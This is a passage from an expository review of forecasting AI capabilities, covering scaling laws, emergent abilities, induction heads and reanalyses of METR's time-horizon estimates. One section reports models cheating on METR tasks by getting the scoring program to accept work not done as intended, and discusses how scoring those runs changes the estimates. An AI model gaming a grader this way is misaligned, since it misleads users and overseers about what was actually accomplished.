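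| Zhang and colleagues | Thousands of leaderboard models; 6 benchmarks | Models from the following quarter, within the same range of compute | Share of models below the curve off by 2.2 points |

The first test compares a power law with a more flexible broken power law, and the power law did slightly better on average. Each curve gave the better forecast on six benchmarks. The broken power law made larger errors when it was wrong, with a worst error of 8.1 points compared with 5.6 for the power law, both on GSM8K. The power law's forecasts also generally changed less when the team moved the cut-off between fitted and held-out runs. On these data, the broken power law's four additional parameters did not improve the forecasts, but they did little harm on most benchmarks.

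In the test with several ratios, the average error was 0.9 points on the runs used for the fit and 1.8 on the held-out runs. Reporting only the first figure would have understated the forecast error by half.

In the ranking test, predictors did better when they were chosen using the scores they were meant to predict. The held-out correlations given earlier for *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* were 0.54 for a single measure and 0.78 for a combination of three. Selecting the measures using scores on all six benchmarks raised the correlations to 0.62 and 0.88. A method that weighted all 80 of the paper's measures reached 0.81 on held-out benchmarks.

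These figures are better evidence about new benchmarks than about new models, because the paper calculated the correlation for each selection over all 18 models, including the random 60% used to make that selection. A correct ranking also does not indicate how high any model will score.

Zhang and colleagues instead estimated how well the best models do at a given level of compute. They fitted a sigmoid meant to have 98% of models below it, then checked what share of the next quarter's models fell below the same curve. On four of the six benchmarks, that share was within 2 percentage points of 98%. The exceptions were MATH Level 5, where newer models kept scoring above the earlier curve, and to a lesser extent IFEval, a test of following instructions.

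That check can't catch a curve that is too high. The share can exceed its 98% target by at most 2 points, so a curve drawn at a score of 100% for every model would pass. So Zhang and colleagues also report the pinball loss, which penalises a curve for being too high as well as too low, although it weights each point too low 49 times as heavily as each point too high. On later models, the sigmoid's pinball loss was 21% lower than that of a flat line, which gives the same score at every level of compute. A more flexible curve matched the models used for fitting slightly better than the sigmoid did, but its error in the share of later models was slightly larger.

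### Why the tests disagree

The results above look encouraging, but Lourie and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, they found that only a minority of scaling laws for individual tasks extrapolate reliably. Much of the contrast arises because the researchers were predicting different things.

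In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties*, one team trained all the models with the same architecture and a consistent procedure for choosing the training settings, so the forecast applies to a larger model trained by that team in the same way. Models on a public leaderboard differ in their data and in the additional training after the main run, and two models with the same compute can have very different scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore predict the upper limit of scores instead of the average, but better training methods can raise that limit, as happened in mathematics.

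Ruan and colleagues (2024) fitted what they call observational scaling laws to public models from different developers. They placed the models on a common scale of capability inferred from their scores on many benchmarks. This method avoids training new models and does not assume that compute is equally productive for every developer. It works only if many models already have informative scores, so it is of little help with a new task that nearly all of them fail.

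The error from a wrong slope grows with the range of the extrapolation. If a curve's slope is off by 2 points per tenfold increase in compute, the forecast will be off by 1.7 points at 6.7 times the compute, 2.5 points at 18 times and 6 points at a thousand times. Zhang and colleagues extrapolated only in time, not in compute, so their results provide little evidence about forecasts for a model larger than any before it.

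An error also has to be compared with the change the analyst was trying to predict. On a benchmark where scores rise by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 6.7-fold increase should raise them by about 8 points, so an error of 2 points is a quarter of the expected gain. If scores rise by only 2 points per tenfold increase, a forecast with that error is no better than predicting no change.

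Gadre and colleagues kept only 17 of their 46 tasks, and *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* excluded runs that scored close to chance from its fit. Analysing all 46 tasks instead of those 17 could reverse the conclusions about the same models.

### Smooth and predictable are different properties

A smooth curve can still be unpredictable, because the forecaster has only the scores of smaller models, and these may not determine the rest of the curve. In the broken power law example, all the curves are smooth, but the small models' scores give no information about the larger models' scores. The two Chinchilla fits show a milder version of this problem with real data. Both are smooth and match most of the runs well, but they lead to different advice for a larger model.

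For benchmarks on which small models already score well above chance, the tests support forecasts over a less than tenfold increase in compute, with typical errors of a few points, as long as the training method stays the same. There is much less evidence that forecasts work for tasks on which small models still appear to fail completely. Measuring very low pass rates, as PassUntil does, can help when those rates are above zero. Measuring the probability a model assigns to the steps of an expert solution may also help, because the decisive steps may get a high probability even when the model cannot yet solve the problem. If neither measurement changes before the score does, fitting a different curve cannot supply the missing information.

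A steep rise can still be predictable if different model families start to improve on a task at the same training loss.

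## Jumps that remain after the metric is changed

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found four benchmarks on which models of three sizes all began to improve when their training loss fell to about 2.2. On the two benchmarks where they also tried continuous metrics, the models still did no better than guessing until their loss reached that point.

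### Scores plotted against loss

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens, for roughly 200 checkpoints in all. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each to a planned total of between 33 and 500 billion tokens. All the models shared a tokeniser, a basic architecture and a mixture of English and Chinese training text.

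When the team plotted scores against compute, models of different sizes formed separate curves on most tasks, but they fell on a single curve when the team plotted scores against loss. A small model trained for a long time therefore scored about the same as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three large runs scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The 28 smaller runs never clearly did better than guessing, so the evidence for the threshold comes from three training runs that used the same data.

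LLaMA and Pythia scores also lined up when plotted against loss, but these public models could not confirm the jump at a loss of 2.2. Even the largest Pythia model did no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's checkpoints. A loss of 2.2 also means something different for another developer's model, because loss depends on the tokeniser and the training text. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a shared text, with a correction for vocabulary size.

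They propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. For a fixed amount of training data, they use a loss curve of the form L(N) = E + (N₀/N)^α, so a loss threshold η corresponds to a model size of

N = N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α)

Small errors in the threshold matter in this formula. With E = 1.7 and α = 0.3, for example, lowering the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 multiplies the number of parameters a model needs by 2.1.

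### Why a Brier score of 0.75 means guessing

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues recalculated the results with the average probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has the same Brier score on every question:

(1 − 1/4)² + 3 × (0 − 1/4)² = 9/16 + 3/16 = 0.75

With K options, the result is 1 − 1/K. A model that ignores the question can't beat 0.75 if each letter is correct equally often, which was the case on both benchmarks. If it always gives the four letters the probabilities q₁ to q₄, its expected score is

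0.75 + (q₁ − 1/4)² + (q₂ − 1/4)² + (q₃ − 1/4)² + (q₄ − 1/4)²

A model that always gives A 100% scores 1.5, and one that gives A 40% and the other letters 20% each scores 0.78. Both can improve to 0.75 by giving each letter 25%, without learning anything about the questions.

The Brier score improved while the loss was still above 2.2, but it was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Du and colleagues therefore do not count the early improvement as progress on the task. However, a model can answer more accurately than chance and still score above 0.75. For example, a model that is certain of every answer and right 40% of the time scores 1.2. The average probability of the correct option is more informative here, because any fixed preference for certain letters gives exactly 25%. That average also began to improve only around the threshold.

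Du and colleagues use the same baseline to question the LaMDA comparison, in which Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found that jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They infer from the low values in the plot of that comparison that Schaeffer's team had divided each score by the number of options. Guessing would then score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. If the inference is right, the smaller models improved smoothly only towards the level of guessing, and a sign of real knowledge still appeared only at the largest size.

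They raise a related objection to Xia and colleagues (2023), who found that the probability of the correct option increased smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. The wrong options also became more probable during training, and the correct ones became more probable than the wrong ones only near the end.

Du and colleagues applied the two continuous metrics to only half of the evidence for the threshold. They scored both versions of GSM8K only by exact match, which can keep a score near zero while the probability of each correct token rises.

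### A break or a slow start

Where scores first rise above chance, the curve appears to change slope rather than jump. In Du and colleagues' formula, the score stays at chance until loss falls to a threshold, then rises as loss falls further. The formula would allow a jump at the threshold, but they describe scores as climbing gradually after it.

Even the corner between the flat part and the climb may be rounded. The table compares an invented sharp-cornered curve with the smooth curve 25 + 2.5 × ln(1 + exp((2.2 − L)/0.05)), where L is the loss.

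| Loss | Accuracy with a sharp corner | Accuracy on the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2.3 | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| 2.2 | 25.0% | 26.7% |
| 2.1 | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| 2.0 | 35.0% | 35.0% |

The curves differ by at most 1.7 points. The score from random guessing varies by about 0.7 points either way on MMLU's 14,042 questions and by 2.3 points on the 1,346 C-Eval questions that Du and colleagues used. A checkpoint at a loss of 2.2 could therefore distinguish the curves on MMLU but not on C-Eval, and a slightly tighter bend would be undetectable on both.

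For forecasting, it hardly matters which curve is right, because neither gives a usable sign of the coming rise at a loss of 2.3. Once one model has passed the threshold, its developer can estimate when a larger model trained on the same data will pass it, but developers have no such warning for the first model.

The question format might explain the threshold, since the OLMo model described earlier could not answer MMLU questions by letter until well into its training. Du and colleagues point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with similar prompts, improved from the start. They suggest that MMLU is simply harder, but they did not test it in a format without letters.

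### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) changed the models' training instead of the metric. They argue that models differ in how much practice they have had with the kind of question in a benchmark. Such practice is legitimate and does not require seeing the test questions. To remove this difference, they fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on the same task data before testing it. The jumps gradually disappeared as this training increased, because smaller models also began to score above chance.

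Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used the same effect to make forecasts in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of task data and found that more data moved the point of emergence towards less capable models. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it back to models that had only a few examples in the prompt. On MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks, the extrapolation could in some cases predict whether models with up to four times the compute would score above chance. Fine-tuning therefore lets forecasters get information from models that would otherwise all score at chance.

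Moving a jump and removing it can look the same on a plot. In the invented example below, accuracy stays at 25% up to a critical amount of compute and then rises by 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Task training | Critical compute (FLOPs) | Score at 10²⁰ | At 10²¹ | At 10²² | At 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²² | 25% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Some | 10²¹ | 25% | 25% | 40% | 55% |
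| A lot | 10¹⁹ | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% |

The last row rises in a straight line only because its corner lies below the smallest model on the plot. An analyst would have to test smaller models to find out whether the corner is gone.

These results suggest that the loss threshold near 2.2 for MMLU and GSM8K is not fixed. Training on a corpus with more exam questions and worked mathematics problems would probably let models score above chance at a higher loss. But fine-tuning can teach an ability as well as reveal one, so a small model's success after fine-tuning does not show that it could already do the task.

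### Removing the examples from the prompt

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) changed the prompt. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. In over 1,000 experiments, they compared models with and without such examples, and with and without training to follow instructions, which they regard as another way of drawing on in-context learning. Without either the examples or the training, most of the reported emergent abilities did not appear. They attribute the remaining abilities to memory and knowledge of language.

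Their control lowers the large models' scores, and fine-tuning on the task raises the small models' scores, so both flatten the curve. GPT-3's scores on four-digit addition, given earlier, show how large the effect of examples can be.

This leaves fewer separate abilities to explain, but large and small models still differ. If large models can use examples for these tasks and small ones can't, then in-context learning itself has improved with scale, and someone who writes prompts with examples will still see the jump.

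### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a simple form of in-context learning that emerges during training. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. Once "Dursley" has appeared as the tokens "Durs" and "ley", the head predicts "ley" the next time "Durs" appears. This relies on another head in an earlier layer that records what came before each token, so a one-layer model can't combine the two heads in this way.

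Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This measure has no threshold or all-or-nothing rule, yet it improved abruptly early in training, during the same short period when induction heads formed. The ordinary loss curve also had a small bump in that period. In small models, they intervened on the heads and observed the effect on in-context learning, but most of their evidence for larger models was correlational.

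The change is sharp in the Pythia checkpoints. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how much better Pythia models predict a random sequence the second time it appears. The advantage rose from 0.022 nats (the unit of loss used throughout) after 1.07 billion training tokens to 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. The change came in the same interval in all five sets of checkpoints he tested, from models with 70 to 410 million parameters.

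This jump happens during training and has little to do with model size. Plotting the finished models by parameter count would not reveal it, because all of them had learned to copy long before training ended, although the smallest later lost part of the ability. Induction heads show that a network can change abruptly on a continuous measure, but they do not explain why large models succeed on a benchmark where smaller finished models fail.

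The checkpoints are also too far apart to establish a discontinuity, since the amount of training doubled between them. Howe tested his own small models much more often and saw a gradual improvement before the steep one. Training usually changes a network's parameters in many small steps, so frequent enough measurements of a continuous metric should show the intermediate values.

### Forecasting the change in a single run

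Howe also tried to predict when the change would happen. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. The models learned to copy repeated sequences between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. As a warning signal, he used the strength of the head that attends to the previous token, which induction heads depend on. The signal came a median of 975 steps before the change, or about 15% of the training up to the change, and its rank correlation with the time of the change was 0.977.

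A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. So a high correlation alone is a poor measure of a forecast.

Howe trained networks that could not learn to copy, either because the language contained no repetition or because the network had only one layer. The warning signal gave no false alarms on these runs. He then designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself, and the signal gave a false alarm in all 10 runs that could not learn to copy. He eliminated these false alarms by also requiring a small early improvement in copying at the same test.

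The forecasts began as a fixed delay. With 15 runs for calibration, an interval 300 steps wide contained the true time in all 15 of the others, and the same rule succeeded in 19 of 20 new runs with a wider network or a different language. But halving either the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of text per training step) more than doubled the delay. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio:

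time of change ≈ 1.19 × time of warning

For new settings he allowed a range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the time of the warning, and all five runs in a final test fell inside it. This test is weak because the range is wide. For a warning at step 5,500, it runs from about 6,100 to 7,500, almost as wide as the entire spread among his first 30 runs. The narrow intervals are more impressive, but they hold only for settings that keep the pace of learning similar.

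### Several measures of one small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden changes without choosing a benchmark. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. During training they tracked the average word length in its output, the numbers of correct and incorrect words, vocabulary variety and several statistics of the word distribution. They report that these measures changed together, when the model began producing real words instead of random fragments, while the loss curves showed no transition.

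Simultaneous jumps in several measures are weaker evidence against the metric argument than the number of measures suggests. A word is correct only if every character in it is, so counting correct words works like exact match. If the model's probability of getting each character right, independently of the others, rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, its probability of getting a five-letter word right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The metric argument therefore predicts a sudden rise in correct words even when the loss changes smoothly. Several measures can also change together because they all depend on whether the model writes real words, so they are not independent evidence.

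### How far results on small models carry

The induction-head results show that not every abrupt change comes from the metric. The clusters of successful and failed runs that Zhao and colleagues found under a continuous error score show this too. Neither result shows how many of the jumps on published scaling plots come from something other than the metric. A score on MMLU or GSM8K combines many skills, so a sudden change in one of them may barely affect the total.

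Forecasting is even harder to transfer to the largest models. Howe notes that induction heads have a known precursor, but most of the abilities that worry developers do not. Howe adds that a developer trains a frontier model only once, so there is no group of similar runs for calibrating the warning and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms.

Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the debates over metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss what emergence is. He defines an ability as emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from the behaviour of single neurons. Such an ability could still improve smoothly with scale, so scaling plots can neither confirm nor refute emergence in this sense.

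### The order in which abilities appear

If abilities always appeared in the same order, a developer could get some warning of a rise even if nobody could predict its exact time. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether the order is consistent using 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, making it plural or translating it. Of these, 38 were composite tasks that chain simpler ones, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. They tested about 20 checkpoints per model, for models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each task first passed a fixed accuracy under exact match.

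With a threshold of 80%, the models learned the tasks in similar orders. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying came early in every model, and translation came later than changes to a word's form. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, which raises the correlation between two models that fail at the same tasks.

The agreement dropped substantially when the team instead recorded the point at which a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. A model whose best score on a task is 4% reaches half of that at 2%, and the task then counts as learned even though the model almost always fails. Liu and colleagues prefer the fixed threshold for this reason.

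But the order can also depend on which fixed threshold they choose, even if every task improves smoothly. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, gives the formula. If the error on a task falls as L∞ + C × x^(−α), where x is the amount of training and L∞ is the error that remains at any scale, then it reaches a permitted error ε at

x = (C/(ε − L∞))^(1/α)

Suppose L∞ is zero for two tasks. Task A starts with a lower error than task B (C = 1 rather than 2) but improves more slowly (α = 0.2 rather than 0.4).

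| Permitted error | Training needed for task A | Training needed for task B | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 14 | A |
| 0.5 | 32 | 32 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 412 | 115 | B |

Wang reanalysed the results that Liu and colleagues had released for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. He tested whether models learn two tasks in the same order more often when one task is a component of the other, compared with pairs of simple tasks that have no such link. He repeated the analysis with five thresholds and with two measures that need no threshold: the average accuracy over all checkpoints and the time of the steepest rise. The table gives the additional agreement between models for linked pairs, in percentage points, for two ways of selecting the tasks.

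| Measure | Main selection (29 tasks) | Alternative selection (27 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% accuracy | 25.0 | 20.7 |
| 40% accuracy | 23.5 | −2.9 |
| 50% accuracy | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| 60% accuracy | 4.2 | −5.9 |
| 70% accuracy | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Average accuracy | 12.8 | 14.2 |
| Steepest rise | 27.8 | 19.2 |

An analyst would report a clear effect from the 30% threshold alone but almost none from the 60% threshold. The threshold results are also very noisy. They are based on 11 to 17 linked pairs in the main selection and 5 to 7 in the alternative, and every uncertainty range in the main selection includes zero.

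The comparison was also unfair because every linked pair contains a composite task and the comparison pairs contain none. For each composite task, Wang therefore compared its own components with other simple tasks. In the main selection, the additional agreement fell to 2.9 points for average accuracy and to −6.8 points for the steepest rise. Much of the apparent effect of the links thus came from comparing different kinds of task. Models may still learn tasks in a similar order, but Wang's results give little support to the idea that components determine that order.

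Six of the 20 composite tasks in the main selection were not composite in practice. For example, reversing a single letter does nothing, so "lowercase and reverse" is the same task as "lowercase" when all the inputs are single letters.

A model could also score higher on a harder task than on a simpler one. At one checkpoint, an OLMo model scored 81% when it had to give the first letter of a word as a capital, but only 7% when it just had to give the first letter. Wang attributes such reversals to stricter answer formats in the simple tasks.

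Question format similarly affects when a model appears to know a fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a model on the same facts in several formats throughout training. The model became competent at completing a sentence after 70,000 steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. Multiple-choice questions with a negation took 868,000 steps, more than ten times as long as sentence completion, and judging whether a statement is true took longer still.

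## Reanalyses of METR's time horizons

Most of the curves so far show test scores, which cannot rise above 100%. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, instead measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR's chart of horizons against release dates shows roughly exponential growth, and people often cite it as evidence of how fast AI is improving. A horizon cannot be observed directly, so METR estimates it in several steps. Analysts inside and outside METR have varied these steps to see how much the results change.

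### From human times to a doubling time

METR first measures how long the tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a suite of 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, each scored by a program. Typically about four engineers attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used a time supplied by an expert.

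Each model then attempts the tasks, usually several times each. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

A higher α means a more capable model, and β is the amount by which the log odds of success fall each time the human time doubles. The curve crosses 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so

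50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

An invented model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.7 has a horizon of 2⁶ = 64 minutes:

| Human time | 1 minute | 16 minutes | 64 minutes | 4.3 hours | 17 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 99% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long the model works. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model fails half of the tasks that take a person that long, and it may spend much more or less time on them.

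Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, with release date on the horizontal axis. If the line rises by s doublings per day, the doubling time is 1/s days.

As on any plot against release date, the slope combines the effects of compute, data and training methods. It also reflects developers' growing use of AI in their own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to this use of AI. Anyone who extends the line assumes that the combined effect of these changes will continue at the same pace.

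### Where the trend line starts

The doubling time depends heavily on which models the trend line is fitted to. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR reported a different doubling time for each of three starting years. The last two columns below convert these into yearly growth and project a 12-hour horizon, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, two years ahead.

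| First year in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 160 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 570 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 3,500 hours |

The forecasts range from one month to almost two years of work, assuming 40-hour weeks. If progress sped up in 2024, the line from 2019 predicts too little because it includes the earlier, slower pace. Otherwise, the line from 2024 may be too steep because of a run of good results. Choosing 2024 because the later points lie above the old line also tends to overstate the change. A fairer test would fix the starting date now and compare the forecasts with the results of models released afterwards.

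The most recent points are the least certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, the leading model two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and its lower end is below the GPT-5.2 estimate. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

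Charts of the trend usually show only the models that were at the frontier when they were released, so the line tracks the best result so far. Such lines are biased upward, and the bias grows with the noise in the estimates. Recent models have wider confidence intervals, which means the end of the trend could look steeper than it is.

### Curves that agree about the past

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four possible shapes for the trend to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. He estimated the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together, whereas METR estimates each horizon first and then fits a line through the results.

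Moss compared the four fits by how much probability each gave to held-out results. Their total log probabilities differed by at most about 6 over the whole dataset, and their Brier scores were nearly the same. He concludes that all four describe the past equally well, although they disagree strongly about the future. He still considers METR's two-step method good modelling that "gets the main story right".

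Invented horizons show how this can happen. In the middle column, the horizon doubles three times a year. In the columns on either side, the number of doublings per year steadily falls or rises.

| Years after the first model | Slowing down | Steady | Speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 minutes | 1 minute | 1.2 minutes |
| 1 | 9.5 minutes | 8 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 2 | 76 minutes | 64 minutes | 54 minutes |
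| 3 | 7.2 hours | 8.5 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 | 29 hours | 68 hours | 160 hours |
| 5 | 81 hours | 550 hours | 3,700 hours |

Through year 3, the outer columns stay within a fifth of the middle one, a difference much too small for METR to detect for a single recent model. In year 5, the outer columns differ from each other by a factor of 45. More tasks would narrow the interval around each horizon, but the quickest way to tell such curves apart is to wait for newer models and measure them well.

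The data are thus much stronger evidence of fast growth over the measured period than of any particular rate for the next few years. A forecaster who reports only the straight line's margin of error leaves out the larger uncertainty about the trend's shape.

### The slope of each model's curve

A strong model's horizon also depends on how steeply its success curve falls. METR's March 2026 research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* describes how METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme when data are scarce. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

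Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. The fitted curve then reaches 50% at about 20 hours if the slope β is 0.6, but at about 16 hours (20% less) if β is 0.7. For a weaker model whose 50% point lies in the middle of the suite, a small change in the slope hardly moves the horizon, because there are plenty of tasks on both sides of that point.

A 20% cut in a model's time horizon equals about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress if horizons double every 89 days. That matters little for the long-run trend, but it can change which of two recent models appears to lead.

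METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are useful to anyone who needs more reliable work. Under the logistic formula,

80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.39/β)

where 1.39 is the log odds of an 80% chance. The two horizons therefore come from the same two fitted numbers. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), published in January, warns that a model can get a lower 80% horizon by improving on tasks at which it succeeds only 20% of the time. If the invented model above starts to solve a few very long tasks, its curve gets flatter. Should β fall from 0.7 to 0.5 while the 50% horizon rises from 64 to 80 minutes, the 80% horizon drops from 16 to 12 minutes, even if the model does no worse on any task.

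Moss considers the published 80% horizons wrong by an order of magnitude. In its January note, METR recommends a more flexible curve. It says that the 80% figure began as something of an afterthought and that it wanted a method people could easily understand. Because the 50% and 80% horizons are not separate measurements, their similar growth rates are weaker confirmation of the trend than two separate measurements would be.

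### Counting runs in which the model cheated

How cheating is scored can change a model's time horizon far more than the choice of curve does. A model cheats when it gets the scoring program to accept its work without doing the task as intended. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs. The horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when runs with cheating were discarded, and over 270 hours when cheating counted as success.

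The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a year and a half of progress. The two higher estimates are also far longer than any task in the suite, the longest of which take people about 30 hours, so they depend on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond METR's data.

In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks. It solves 30 honestly, fails 40 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the analyst discards the cheating attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first two rules and longer under the third.

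Counting cheating as failure suits a user who wants the task done as requested, but it can understate ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding runs with cheating amounts to assuming that the model would have succeeded on them as often as it did on the others. If models cheat mostly when they cannot find a real solution, this estimate will be too high. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model satisfies the scoring program. That is a different skill from software engineering, although a safety researcher may also want to know about it.

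All models on a trend line need to be scored under the same rule for cheating. If older models rarely cheated and newer ones often do, changing the rule mainly moves the newest points, which changes the slope.

### Letting difficulty bend

All these estimates assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* (2025) points out that many other curves also fit the success rates and still give an exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 models and all 228 tasks to test how much the assumption affects the horizons themselves.

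They started from a version METR had tried in its March note, in which each model has its own α but all share one slope β. METR had found that this predicts held-out results better than giving each model its own slope. A shared slope makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must have the same doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f:

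ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here f is a monotone spline, which can rise or stay level but never fall, so a longer task never counts as easier on average. METR had also tried splines, fitting a separate one to each model, but these did not beat the simpler fit. Nguyen and Fithian think the separate splines were probably the problem. The combined results of 26 models provide much more evidence about the shape of the curve than a single model's results, which leave it uncertain.

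Their other version uses item response theory, a method that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together. Each task gets its own difficulty θ:

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

METR's suite has 79 families, or groups of similar tasks. The two effects allow one 15-minute task to be much harder for AI than another. The method calculates a model's success rate at a given human time by averaging over the range of difficulties that tasks of that length can have.

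Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, so this version also gives them less weight. If attempts were independent, the shared-slope fit would predict that about 60% of model-task pairs have only successes or only failures, but the actual share was 83%.

### Testing the new fits on tasks left out

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each version to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been left out once. Dividing the tasks individually would have made the test too easy, because similar tasks from the same family could have been used to fit the version being tested.

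They scored the predictions in four ways. Two were the Brier score and the average negative log probability of the results. The other two judge only the estimated horizon. For the horizon at success level q, the penalty is

- q for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon
- 1 − q for each success on a task longer than the horizon

At the 80% level, a failure on a shorter task therefore costs four times as much as a success on a longer one. (The paper averages the penalty over nearby levels because the result at a single level is noisy.)

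Analysts also have to decide how much weight to give each task. Nguyen and Fithian tried three weightings: equal weight for every task, equal weight for every task family, and METR's own compromise between the two. With four scores, this gave 12 comparisons. The shared slope did better than METR's original method in 11 of them, and both new versions did better than the shared slope in all 12.

The 12 favorable results are not independent, because every comparison uses the same runs. Much of the gain came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest values.

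### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The fitted function f is close to a straight line for most human times but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On METR's suite, a task that takes a person half an hour is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore required much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

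The next table shows how a flat stretch affects the time horizons of five invented models whose ability rises in equal steps. Difficulty increases by one unit per doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it increases by a tenth of a unit per doubling. The last column instead uses a constant increase per doubling, chosen so that the two conversions match at both ends.

| Ability | Horizon with a flat stretch | Horizon with a straight conversion |
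|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 0 | 2 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| 1 | 46 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2 | 92 minutes | 50 minutes |
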